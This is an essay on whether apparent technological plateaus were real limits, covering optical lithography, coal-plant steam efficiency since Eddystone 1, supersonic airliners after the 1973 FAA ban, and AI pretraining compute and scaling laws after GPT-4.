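Experts also underestimated how far optical lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, could improve, though here engineers never abandoned the old technology. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the forecasts using over a hundred interviews and the development costs of every project from 1962 to 1986. The smallest feature that light can print is about k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k₁ depends on the light-sensitive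 coating and the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s experts assumed a k₁ of 1, an aperture of at most 0.167 and a wavelength of at least 0.24 micrometres, which gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres. The formula was correct, but all three values were guesses about future engineering. Lens makers raised the aperture to 0.43 and more, chipmakers learned to tolerate a shallower depth of focus, and better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to 0.5 in research settings. With those values, the same wavelength gives 0.28 micrometres. By 1994 experts had lowered the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years, but they were wrong again. IBM alone had invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, and Pease notes that the X-ray and electron-beam programmes failed to displace optical printing despite their better resolution.

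### Steam power stations and the steels of 1960

Engineers trying to make power stations more efficient had a harder time, because their materials failed. In a coal-fired station, a furnace heats water into steam, the steam drives a turbine, and a condenser turns it back into water. The thermal efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity. No engine that runs on heat can do better than the Carnot efficiency,

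maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot,

where T_cold and T_hot are the lowest and highest temperatures in the cycle, in kelvin. With steam at 610 °C (883 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the maximum is 66%. Real stations fall far short of it, partly because much of the heat enters the water well below the peak temperature.

Engineers can therefore raise efficiency by making the steam hotter or by adding more of the heat at high temperature. They can do the second by raising the pressure. Above about 22 megapascals (MPa), roughly 220 times atmospheric pressure, water turns into steam without boiling, and engineers call a plant that runs above this pressure supercritical. They can also send partly used steam back to the boiler to be heated again, which is called reheat.

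Yeh and Rubin (2007) report in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves* that the efficiency of the best American coal plant rose from 8% in 1900 to 40% in 1960. The record then stalled, and the best plants built since the 1980s reached only 37% to 38%.

Average efficiency levelled off at about the same time. The steam-plant series in the AI Impacts survey is flat from 1960 until it ends in 1970. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) says only that the average for American coal plants stopped improving during the 1960s. *Forward into the Past* (1992), an econometric study of almost all American fossil-fuelled capacity from 1948 to 1987, finds that fuel efficiency improved until the late 1960s and then got worse, particularly in new plants. These dates are compatible because an average can keep rising for years after the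 record stops, as utilities add plants that are better than their old ones.

As with the US Navy's slower fighters, a ceiling can't explain why new plants became worse than those of 1960.

#### Eddystone 1

The 40% plant was Eddystone 1, near Philadelphia. Its designers chose steam at 649 °C and 34.5 MPa, with two stages of reheat. Steel under load slowly stretches, or creeps, at such temperatures. The builders made the hottest parts from austenitic stainless steel, which resists creep well but expands a lot when heated and conducts heat poorly, so thick pieces tend to crack as the plant heats up and cools down.

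After trouble with these parts, the operators lowered the steam to about 610 °C and 32.4 MPa, and the plant ran near those conditions for decades. A well-funded team with the best materials it could get had to give up the temperature it had aimed for, which is evidence of a limit, at least for thick parts made from the steels of 1960.

The reduction lowers the Carnot maximum only from 67% to 66%. American utilities lost more efficiency when they gave up supercritical plants. These plants made up 63% of new coal capacity from 1970 to 1974, according to Yeh and Rubin. But their boiler tubes developed metal fatigue and creep, and deposits from the boiler damaged the turbines. The plants broke down often and were expensive to maintain. By the early 1980s, American utilities had essentially stopped building them and gone back to subcritical plants, many of them with steam at 538 °C and 16.6 MPa.

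An invented example shows why reliability mattered so much. Suppose coal costs $10 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of heat. A plant with 38% efficiency spends $26.30 on coal per MWh of electricity, while one with 42% spends $23.80, a saving of $2.50. Suppose also that whenever the more efficient plant breaks down, the utility must buy replacement power for $40 more per MWh than the plant's own power costs. If that plant loses about 6 more MWh in every 100 to breakdowns than the other plant does, the whole saving is gone. If coal costs twice as much, the saving is gone at about 11 more MWh in every 100.

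#### Why American utilities stopped trying

Unreliable metal was only one reason for the retreat. Yeh and Rubin also point to slower growth in electricity demand from the late 1970s. Utilities wanted smaller plants, in which supercritical boilers are less worthwhile. New pollution rules required scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, and these use some of the plant's own electricity, which lowers its efficiency without making the steam cycle worse.

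Nuclear power also diverted utilities' money from efficiency programmes at fossil-fuelled plants, according to Sam Korellis of the Electric Power Research Institute, quoted in Power Magazine. He was writing about upgrades to existing plants, for which he thought "the biggest hurdles are not technical, they're financial."

The figures for the American fleet support him. The Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the Efficiency of Existing Coal-Fired Power Plants* cites an average efficiency of 32% in 2007, against 37.4% for the best tenth. An average plant that matched the best tenth would have produced about 17% more electricity from the same coal. The average was therefore well below what engineers already knew how to build, but another study cited in the report found that better performance alone couldn't justify the cost of a new plant.

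Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900* instead attributes the plateau that began in the 1970s to diminishing returns. This is partly right, since going from 8% to 40% efficiency saves far more coal than any later improvement could. But diminishing returns don't explain why new American plants got worse, or why plants in other countries then got better.

#### The return in Europe, Japan and China

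European and Japanese utilities adopted improved supercritical plants about 20 years after American utilities had begun to move away from the technology. Coal cost more in Europe and Japan, which made the extra efficiency worth paying for. In the 1990s the best plants in Japan, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands reached net efficiencies of 42% to 44%.

The engineers had better steel. A new family of steels with about 9% to 12% chromium was much stronger at high temperature than older steels of the same kind. These steels also expand less than austenitic steel and conduct heat better. American researchers had developed one of the most important, Grade 91, in the 1970s for nuclear reactors. The engineers also had an easier fuel. Coal high in sulphur and sodium had caused trouble in the American boilers of the 1970s, but Yeh and Rubin say European and Japanese plants did not face this problem.

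China has since built the most efficient plants. In 2009 the power company Shenergy began engineering work on the design that became Pingshan Phase II, with a projected net efficiency of 48.92%, according to Power Magazine. Power Magazine's *China's Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar* reports that the finished 1.4-gigawatt unit reached 49.37%. The efficiency came partly from better steel, but the engineers also changed the plant's layout and improved its turbine, boiler, pumps and fans.

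In 2026 state-owned Datang brought a still hotter plant into service at Yuncheng. CGTN's *World's first 630℃ thermal power unit passes test in China* (2026) credits a new Chinese steel called G115, which engineers first had to learn to weld. The opening date is unclear. Sxcoal's *China Datang commissions world's first 630°C ultra-supercritical coal unit in Mar* reports that Datang announced full commercial operation on 28 March, while Seetao's *The world's first 630 ℃ secondary reheating unit* (2026) says Unit 1 finished its 168-hour trial on 8 June. The two reports may concern different units.

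The news site GMT8 Press gives Unit 1 a generation efficiency of 50.05% and calls it the most efficient coal unit in the world. That claim is doubtful, because generation efficiency usually includes the electricity the plant uses to run its own pumps and fans. If they use 3% of the output, the net efficiency is about 48.5%, slightly below Pingshan's.

Chinese figures also can't be compared directly with Eddystone's 40%. American engineers normally divide a plant's output by the coal's higher heating value, which includes the heat that could be recovered by condensing the water vapour in the exhaust. Chinese engineers normally leave that heat out, which makes the same plant look about two percentage points more efficient. On the American basis, Pingshan's efficiency is about 47%, so it would use roughly 15% less coal than Eddystone for the same electricity, a modest but clear gain over six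 decades.

#### Was the old limit real?

These gains show that 40% was not a ceiling for steam power stations. They don't show that engineers in 1960 could have gone much further, because the later plants used steels that did not exist then. The steam conditions make this plain:

| Plant | Hottest steam | Pressure | Carnot maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddystone 1, as designed | 649 °C | 34.5 MPa | 67% |
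| Eddystone 1, after the reduction | 610 °C | 32.4 MPa | 66% |
| Common subcritical plant | 538 °C | 16.6 MPa | 63% |
| Yuncheng Unit 1, 2026 | 631 °C | 35.5 MPa | 66% |

After 66 years, the plant now said to hold the steam temperature record still runs cooler than Eddystone's designers intended. With better alloys and plenty of money, engineers raised the practical steam temperature by only about 20 °C. Despite this stubborn limit on temperature, efficiency rose much more than a 20 °C increase would suggest, so most of the gain must have come from improvements to other parts of the plant.

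The American plateau therefore had several causes. The steels of 1960 made Eddystone's original temperature impractical, and cheap coal, unreliable boilers and slow growth in demand led utilities to return to less efficient plants. European and Japanese plants exceeded 40% efficiency, so the plateau was not a true ceiling.

Yeh and Rubin's learning curve shows how easily the wrong measure of effort can hide a redirection of effort. They plot the best efficiency against the total capacity of coal plants ever built in the world, and find that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.033 with each doubling of capacity. The horizontal axis is meant to measure experience, but the American plateau is still clearly visible because utilities kept adding capacity during it. They were mostly gaining experience with plants that weren't designed to beat the record.

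Leaving out the plateau years raised the factor to 1.038, and the curve then predicted a best efficiency of 46.4% by about 2030. Pingshan has already slightly exceeded that. One successful prediction is weak support for the method, but a forecaster who had mistaken the American plateau for a ceiling would have done far worse.

### Supersonic airliners after the ban

Work on civil supersonic flight has also resumed but hasn't yet produced a result. Concorde carried passengers at about Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003, and the SR-71 flew much faster, so a technical ceiling does not explain why airliners settled below the speed of sound. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a supersonic airliner that makes money.

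In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1 over land, because the shock waves reach the ground as a loud sonic boom. The ban ruled out supersonic flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which removed much of the reason for developing faster civil aircraft.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, which told the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and regulate supersonic aircraft by their noise instead. An executive order can't rewrite the regulation, so the FAA had to issue its own rules. The change gives companies a better reason to test what aircraft can do, but it isn't evidence of what they can do.

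#### Boom's test flights

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, had already flown a small test aircraft, the XB-1, which carried one pilot and used three engines of a 1950s design. It reached Mach 1.12 on 28 January 2025 and about Mach 1.18 on its last flight, on 10 February. Boom reported that nobody on the ground heard a sonic boom.

The reason is that sound travels faster in warm air. As a shock wave descends into the warmer air near the ground, it bends back upwards, and if the aircraft is slow enough the shock never reaches the surface. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature. In still air, with 217 K at cruising height and 288 K at the ground, the boom stays off the ground below about

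√(288/217) ≈ Mach 1.15.

Wind and weather shift this figure, and Boom thinks an airliner could use the effect at up to about Mach 1.3 in favourable conditions. Cruising the 3,980 kilometres from New York to Los Angeles takes about 4.4 hours at Mach 0.85. It would take about 3.3 hours at Mach 1.15 and 2.9 hours at Mach 1.3. Flying any faster over land would require a noise rule that allows some audible boom.

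The XB-1 flights showed that a small company could build a supersonic aircraft and fly it without disturbing people below. They provide hardly any evidence about an airliner's range, fuel use or running costs, the things that made Concorde so hard to operate at a profit.

#### The airliner

Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over the sea. Boom counts 130 orders and options from American Airlines, United and Japan Airlines, but 95 of these are options. Rolls-Royce stopped working on the engine in 2022, so Boom is developing its own, called Symphony, with several partners.

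In December 2025 Boom announced that it would also sell a version of the engine's core as a stationary turbine for generating electricity, with the data-centre developer Crusoe as the first customer. Boom says the turbine will pay for the airliner and provide many hours of testing. It could also draw engineers away from Overture, especially if generating electricity is the better business. As of late 2026 Overture is still in development and has not flown.

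Several outcomes are possible, and they would mean quite different things:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Overture meets its targets for range, fuel and noise, and airlines make money with it | The long gap after Concorde did not reflect a lasting technical or economic limit |
| It flies as planned, but airlines can't fill it at a profitable fare | An economic limit |
| The engine keeps missing its targets despite enough money and time | A practical limit for supersonic airliners with current engines |
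| Boom runs out of money before it can test the engine properly | Very little about the technology |

Even if Overture succeeds completely, it will not raise the speed record for airliners, because it is designed to be slower than Concorde. Its success would also come more than fifty years after the ban. Boom's engineers have carbon-fibre structures and computer simulations that Concorde's designers lacked, so a profitable Overture would not prove that anyone could have built a profitable supersonic airliner in 1973.

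## AI pretraining: where the compute went after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Until then, each of its numbered flagship models had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-4.5, its first model with much more pretraining compute than GPT-4, came out almost two years later and used only about ten times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers within five months, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

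People who say that pretraining stalled may be talking about model size, training compute, prediction error or capability, and these behaved very differently.

After GPT-4, leading models got smaller, and the compute used to train the best ones rose slowly. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates that leading models of mid-2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, were a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size, with similar or better performance. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, but they didn't necessarily produce the best models.

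Prediction error is the most direct measure of pretraining. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's own code, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

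In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, another blogger, thezvi, sees little difference in the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GPT-4.5, which came between them, is the exception. The error began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in 2026.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects that the flat stretch may be partly an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would get a worse score, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph could hide a real improvement of about that size.

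### Capability kept rising

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch fits a capability C to each model and a difficulty D and slope α to each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point gain needn't mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. These are some of the values from Epoch AI:

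| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was 167.

If capability stalled, it did so in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the index rose by only 2.6 points. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no later model has led it for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

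OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers call such systems "reasoning models" and use "post-training" for all training that follows pretraining. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

GPT-5.2 scored 27 points above GPT-4 even though OpenAI's graph shows little change in prediction error between the two models. Unless the graph is badly misleading, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from something other than better prediction. The dispute is therefore about why pretraining contributed so little to the gain.

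### The reports of a wall

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some employees thought Orion was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their new models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall".

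The best-known source was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, who had championed larger models for years. He told Reuters that month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

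Sutskever knew OpenAI's work from the inside, but he left in May 2024, around the time Epoch thinks the Orion run began. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose appeal to investors depends on the idea that something other than scale is needed. His point about data is also a forecast of a limit, and such forecasts can lead firms to give up too early, as happened with makers of ferrite disk heads. He never published measurements of how far returns had fallen.

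The reports appeared soon after OpenAI had finished its largest pretraining run, so the company had not abandoned pretraining in 2024.

### GPT-4.5

Orion became GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025. OpenAI didn't disclose its training compute, so Epoch AI estimated the size of the training cluster, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips and four months. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost a little under $400 million. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, they performed about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to ten times tmychow's estimate for GPT-4.

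OpenAI's launch figures compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model about 50 times cheaper:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

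GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, but most people had expected more from the successor to GPT-4. The small reasoning model was far ahead in mathematics and coding, which many customers pay for. GPT-4.5's clearest advantage was in factual knowledge, which has limited weight in an index built largely from problem-solving tests.

GPT-4.5's price made the comparison worse. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists developer prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices it lists for GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which it said did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. The two models' index scores are practically equal, at 137.6 and 137.5.

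To test whether GPT-4.5 was worse than its compute should have made it, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024 and presumably trained with similar methods. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To predict GPT-4.5's performance, tmychow fitted a line to the Llama models' benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

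This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in returns. It is weaker evidence that returns were unchanged, because OpenAI also had newer data and better post-training than Meta had used, which could have made up for a weaker return on compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training offered better returns and OpenAI couldn't scale up post-training on a larger model in time.

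Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that new reasoning methods let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustrative example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4.5's cluster imply a run that cost nearly twice as much as the one in the example. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

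OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, so a cheaper recipe doesn't by itself explain why it used a smaller model. Epoch argues that post-training GPT-4.5 would have taken too long, since each experiment on a large model takes more time and more chips, and OpenAI was also short of good post-training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Lower running costs may also have mattered, but Epoch gives them less weight because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

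Epoch had no access to OpenAI's plans, so its account of OpenAI's motives is informed guesswork. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reaches similar conclusions, but its author copy-edited the Epoch piece and used it as a key source, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence. The Transformer article also quotes Josh You, an Epoch analyst, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

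### What developers disclosed about reinforcement learning

Developers have published very little about how much compute they use for RL. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed that results improved with more RL, but its graph had no units for compute. In April 2025 it said that o3 had used about ten times as much training compute as o1. Without a figure for o1, outsiders couldn't calculate how much compute that was.

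The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open, reporting that turning its base model, DeepSeek-V3, into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000. That was about 5% of the $5.6 million cost of training V3, excluding failed experiments. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, 6.6 points above V3 and 2.1 above GPT-4.5. Late in 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. By then, xAI had claimed that the two cost roughly the same for Grok 4.

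Analysts have had to guess at OpenAI's compute figures. Epoch AI assumed that each of the early o-series models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the model it was built on, a range too wide to be of much use for any one model. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch therefore expected the growth to slow within about a year, once RL was no longer a small part of total compute.

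### How OpenAI divided its budget

Final training runs, even very large ones, are a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's accounts with its own estimates for each released model:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
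| Serving OpenAI's customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The underlying documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch also guessed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. Using four years instead would raise the first row by about $2 billion.

A similar pattern appears at two much smaller companies that published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model family, it would be about 12%, though the total would still include the family's research costs.

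These categories don't separate pretraining from RL, because a final run includes both and an experiment may test either. If OpenAI had moved half its experiments from pretraining to RL in 2025, the table for that year could look the same. Chipmakers' accounts didn't separate the two either.

### Had pretraining stopped paying?

GPT-4.5 could have seemed like a small step even if returns to pretraining had not fallen, although falling returns are the simplest explanation. It used about ten times GPT-4's compute, while GPT-4, the model people compared it with, used about 100 times GPT-3's. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, as the usual scaling laws roughly imply, GPT-4.5 should have been half as large a step as GPT-4. The public had also seen two years of improved models in between, which made the step look smaller still.

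OpenAI's error figures support the same conclusion. By thezvi's reading of the graph, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4, and about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. The error fell when OpenAI scaled up pretraining and stayed flat across models for which it had not scaled pretraining up by much.

Some progress also did not show up in the error figures. The mid-2024 models matched GPT-4 at a fraction of its size, and GPT-4o launched at a sixth of GPT-4's price for input and a quarter for output. Better data and methods had made the same level of performance cheaper, and OpenAI used much of the improvement to lower its costs. American carmakers had similarly used better engine technology to increase horsepower.

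None of this rules out a moderate fall in returns. The Information's sources at OpenAI presumably knew what the company had expected from Orion, and the model disappointed them.

### Was reinforcement learning a better buy?

Epoch's claim that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute makes the case for RL easy to calculate. Suppose a developer spends P on pretraining and R on RL, and capability is

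a ln P + b ln R.

Another dollar then adds a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/R if it goes to RL. If a and b are equal, pretraining spending P is $200 million and RL spending R is $2 million, the dollar adds 100 times as much in RL. Tripling RL spending would cost another $4 million, while tripling pretraining spending would cost another $400 million for the same gain.

So a developer could have good reason to move its effort even if pretraining worked as well as ever. The advantage of moving it disappears as R grows, and an even split is best under these assumptions. The formula is a simplification, since RL helps more with mathematics than with factual knowledge and works better on a strong base model.

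The dates fit this explanation well. OpenAI had a working reasoning model in September 2024, at about the time the GPT-4.5 run probably ended, so it had an alternative before the public knew that its large model had disappointed. By the time GPT-4.5 went on sale, o1 had for two months held a higher index score than GPT-4.5 would receive. Analysts presume that o1's base model was GPT-4o.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, attributed the pause to easy gains from reasoning. In a post quoted by Transformer, he wrote, "Pre-training isn't dead", and he expected it to matter again once returns to reasoning became more ordinary.

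### Did the next run have to wait for larger clusters?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed online commentary on AI hardware, argues that people mistook the gap between generations of clusters for a slowdown. The first three columns below use his figures. The last column shows the compute from a 100-day run at 40% of peak speed.

| Year | Largest training system | Peak FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days |
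|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000 newer chips in Abilene, Texas | 1 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

The 2022 system matches most estimates of GPT-4's compute, and the 2024 system comes close to GPT-4.5's. By this account, no developer could have comfortably trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute before 2026. Models come out months after their training begins, so those released in 2023 and 2024 reflect the clusters of 2022 and 2023.

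OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, confirmed part of this. He said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster had available, so the company had to train it across several. Lockwood also quotes him as saying that the next tenfold increase would require better tolerance of hardware faults.

Josh You's estimates for Transformer suggest how much of OpenAI's hardware another jump would have required. OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times GPT-4.5's compute, would have occupied around half of them for three months, when by one estimate serving customers already took 44%. Josh You expected no run of that size before 2027. He also thought a 100-fold increase in a model's compute every two years was unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year, but that one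 every three years might be feasible.

Cluster timing is a good explanation for why OpenAI didn't train a model much larger than GPT-4.5 in 2025, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5. The machines that had trained GPT-4.5 still existed, and OpenAI was getting more. RL gains that took less compute and the pressure to release a model quickly are much better explanations for the smaller model.

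The difficulty of serving large models could also have played a part. A model with several trillion parameters runs efficiently only on machines that link many chips and a lot of memory, and OpenAI was still waiting for enough of these machines in 2025. The shortage would have made another model like GPT-4.5 hard to sell even if OpenAI could train it.

### Toby Ord's case and the replies

Ord argued in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pretraining had stalled. He defines scaling as adding more GPUs, so he doesn't count improvements that researchers make at the same scale. He also accepts that the scaling laws may still hold unchanged.

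He claims that the yearly increase in the compute behind leading models had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each further tenfold increase seemed to be worth less in practice, perhaps because developers had already used all the books and were left with less valuable text. As evidence, he notes that Epoch estimated that OpenAI's leading model almost three years after GPT-4 used only about twice GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had quickly dropped the one model that used ten times as much as GPT-4. He concludes that pretraining's contribution to progress had roughly halved, at least for the time being.

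Nesov and others reply that each tenfold increase in compute had always brought weak returns, and that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to show that this had changed. They also point out that the hardware kept growing about 12-fold every two years. Ord thinks pretraining stalled partly because companies couldn't afford to serve very large models, while his critics see this as a delay that new machines would end.

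The two sides disagree less about the growth rate of compute than it seems. Twelvefold growth every two years is about 3.5-fold a year, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was 3.2-fold a year. Ord's figure of less than threefold is only a little lower. The growth rate fell most sharply before GPT-4. If each numbered model used 100 times the compute of the last, growth was roughly 35-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about fivefold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Very little of that earlier slowdown can be a response to disappointing results, because GPT-4 was a clear success.

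Ord's claim that the best models people actually used for most of 2023 to 2025 had little more pretraining compute behind them than GPT-4 is well supported. His claim about the value of each tenfold increase has weaker support, since GPT-4.5 is the main case and a product can fail because of its price. He also argues that most of the benefit of RL came from letting models write much longer answers, which means that some of the compute moved to serving customers instead of to any kind of training.

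### A smaller share of a growing budget

OpenAI almost certainly used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, but the saving was small compared with its total spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI puts that spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if pretraining GPT-5 had cost nothing, OpenAI would have saved about $400 million compared with GPT-4.5, or 4% of the 2025 total.

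Whether total pretraining effort fell depends mostly on how much experimental compute went to pretraining. Spending on research and development compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the amount spent on pretraining in all its forms fell only if its share dropped by more than 44%, for example from 80% to below 45%. A shift that large is possible, given how fast RL was growing, but no public figure shows that it happened. Spending also understates the growth in compute, because each dollar buys more compute as chips improve.

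OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. This total includes serving customers, so it isn't directly comparable to the $9 billion. Spending on pretraining still rose if its share of the total stayed above a third of its 2025 share.

OpenAI's account of its 2026 progress suggests that it kept working on pretraining in 2025, when GPT-5's smaller training run made it look as though the company had lost interest. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, credits the model to large investments in both pretraining and RL, though a launch announcement naturally presents the spending in a good light. Its prediction-error figures are more useful, since RL on reasoning doesn't lower them. Pachocki attributes their steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and some of that research must have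 been under way in 2025.

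## AI pretraining: what each further gain costs

Each further gain costs more under every explanation of a plateau, so rising costs are weak evidence for any one explanation without a baseline. Researchers have an unusually good baseline for pretraining, called a scaling law. This formula relates a model's error in predicting text to its size and training data, and researchers fit it to many small training runs. It already predicts that each gain will cost more than the last. A new limit would show up as large models making larger errors than the scaling law predicts.

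### The 2022 law and its correction

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average prediction error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The three terms are:

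- E, the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited size and data because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α, the extra error that comes from a model's limited size.
- B/D^β, the extra error that comes from limited training data.

The last two terms add up to the reducible loss. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each term falls.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Earlier advice was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow about equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as their older 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

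The advice was sound, but the fitted values were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph by reading each loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The DeepMind team had averaged a quantity that it should have summed, so its software stopped before it found the best fit. The team also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which added to the error.

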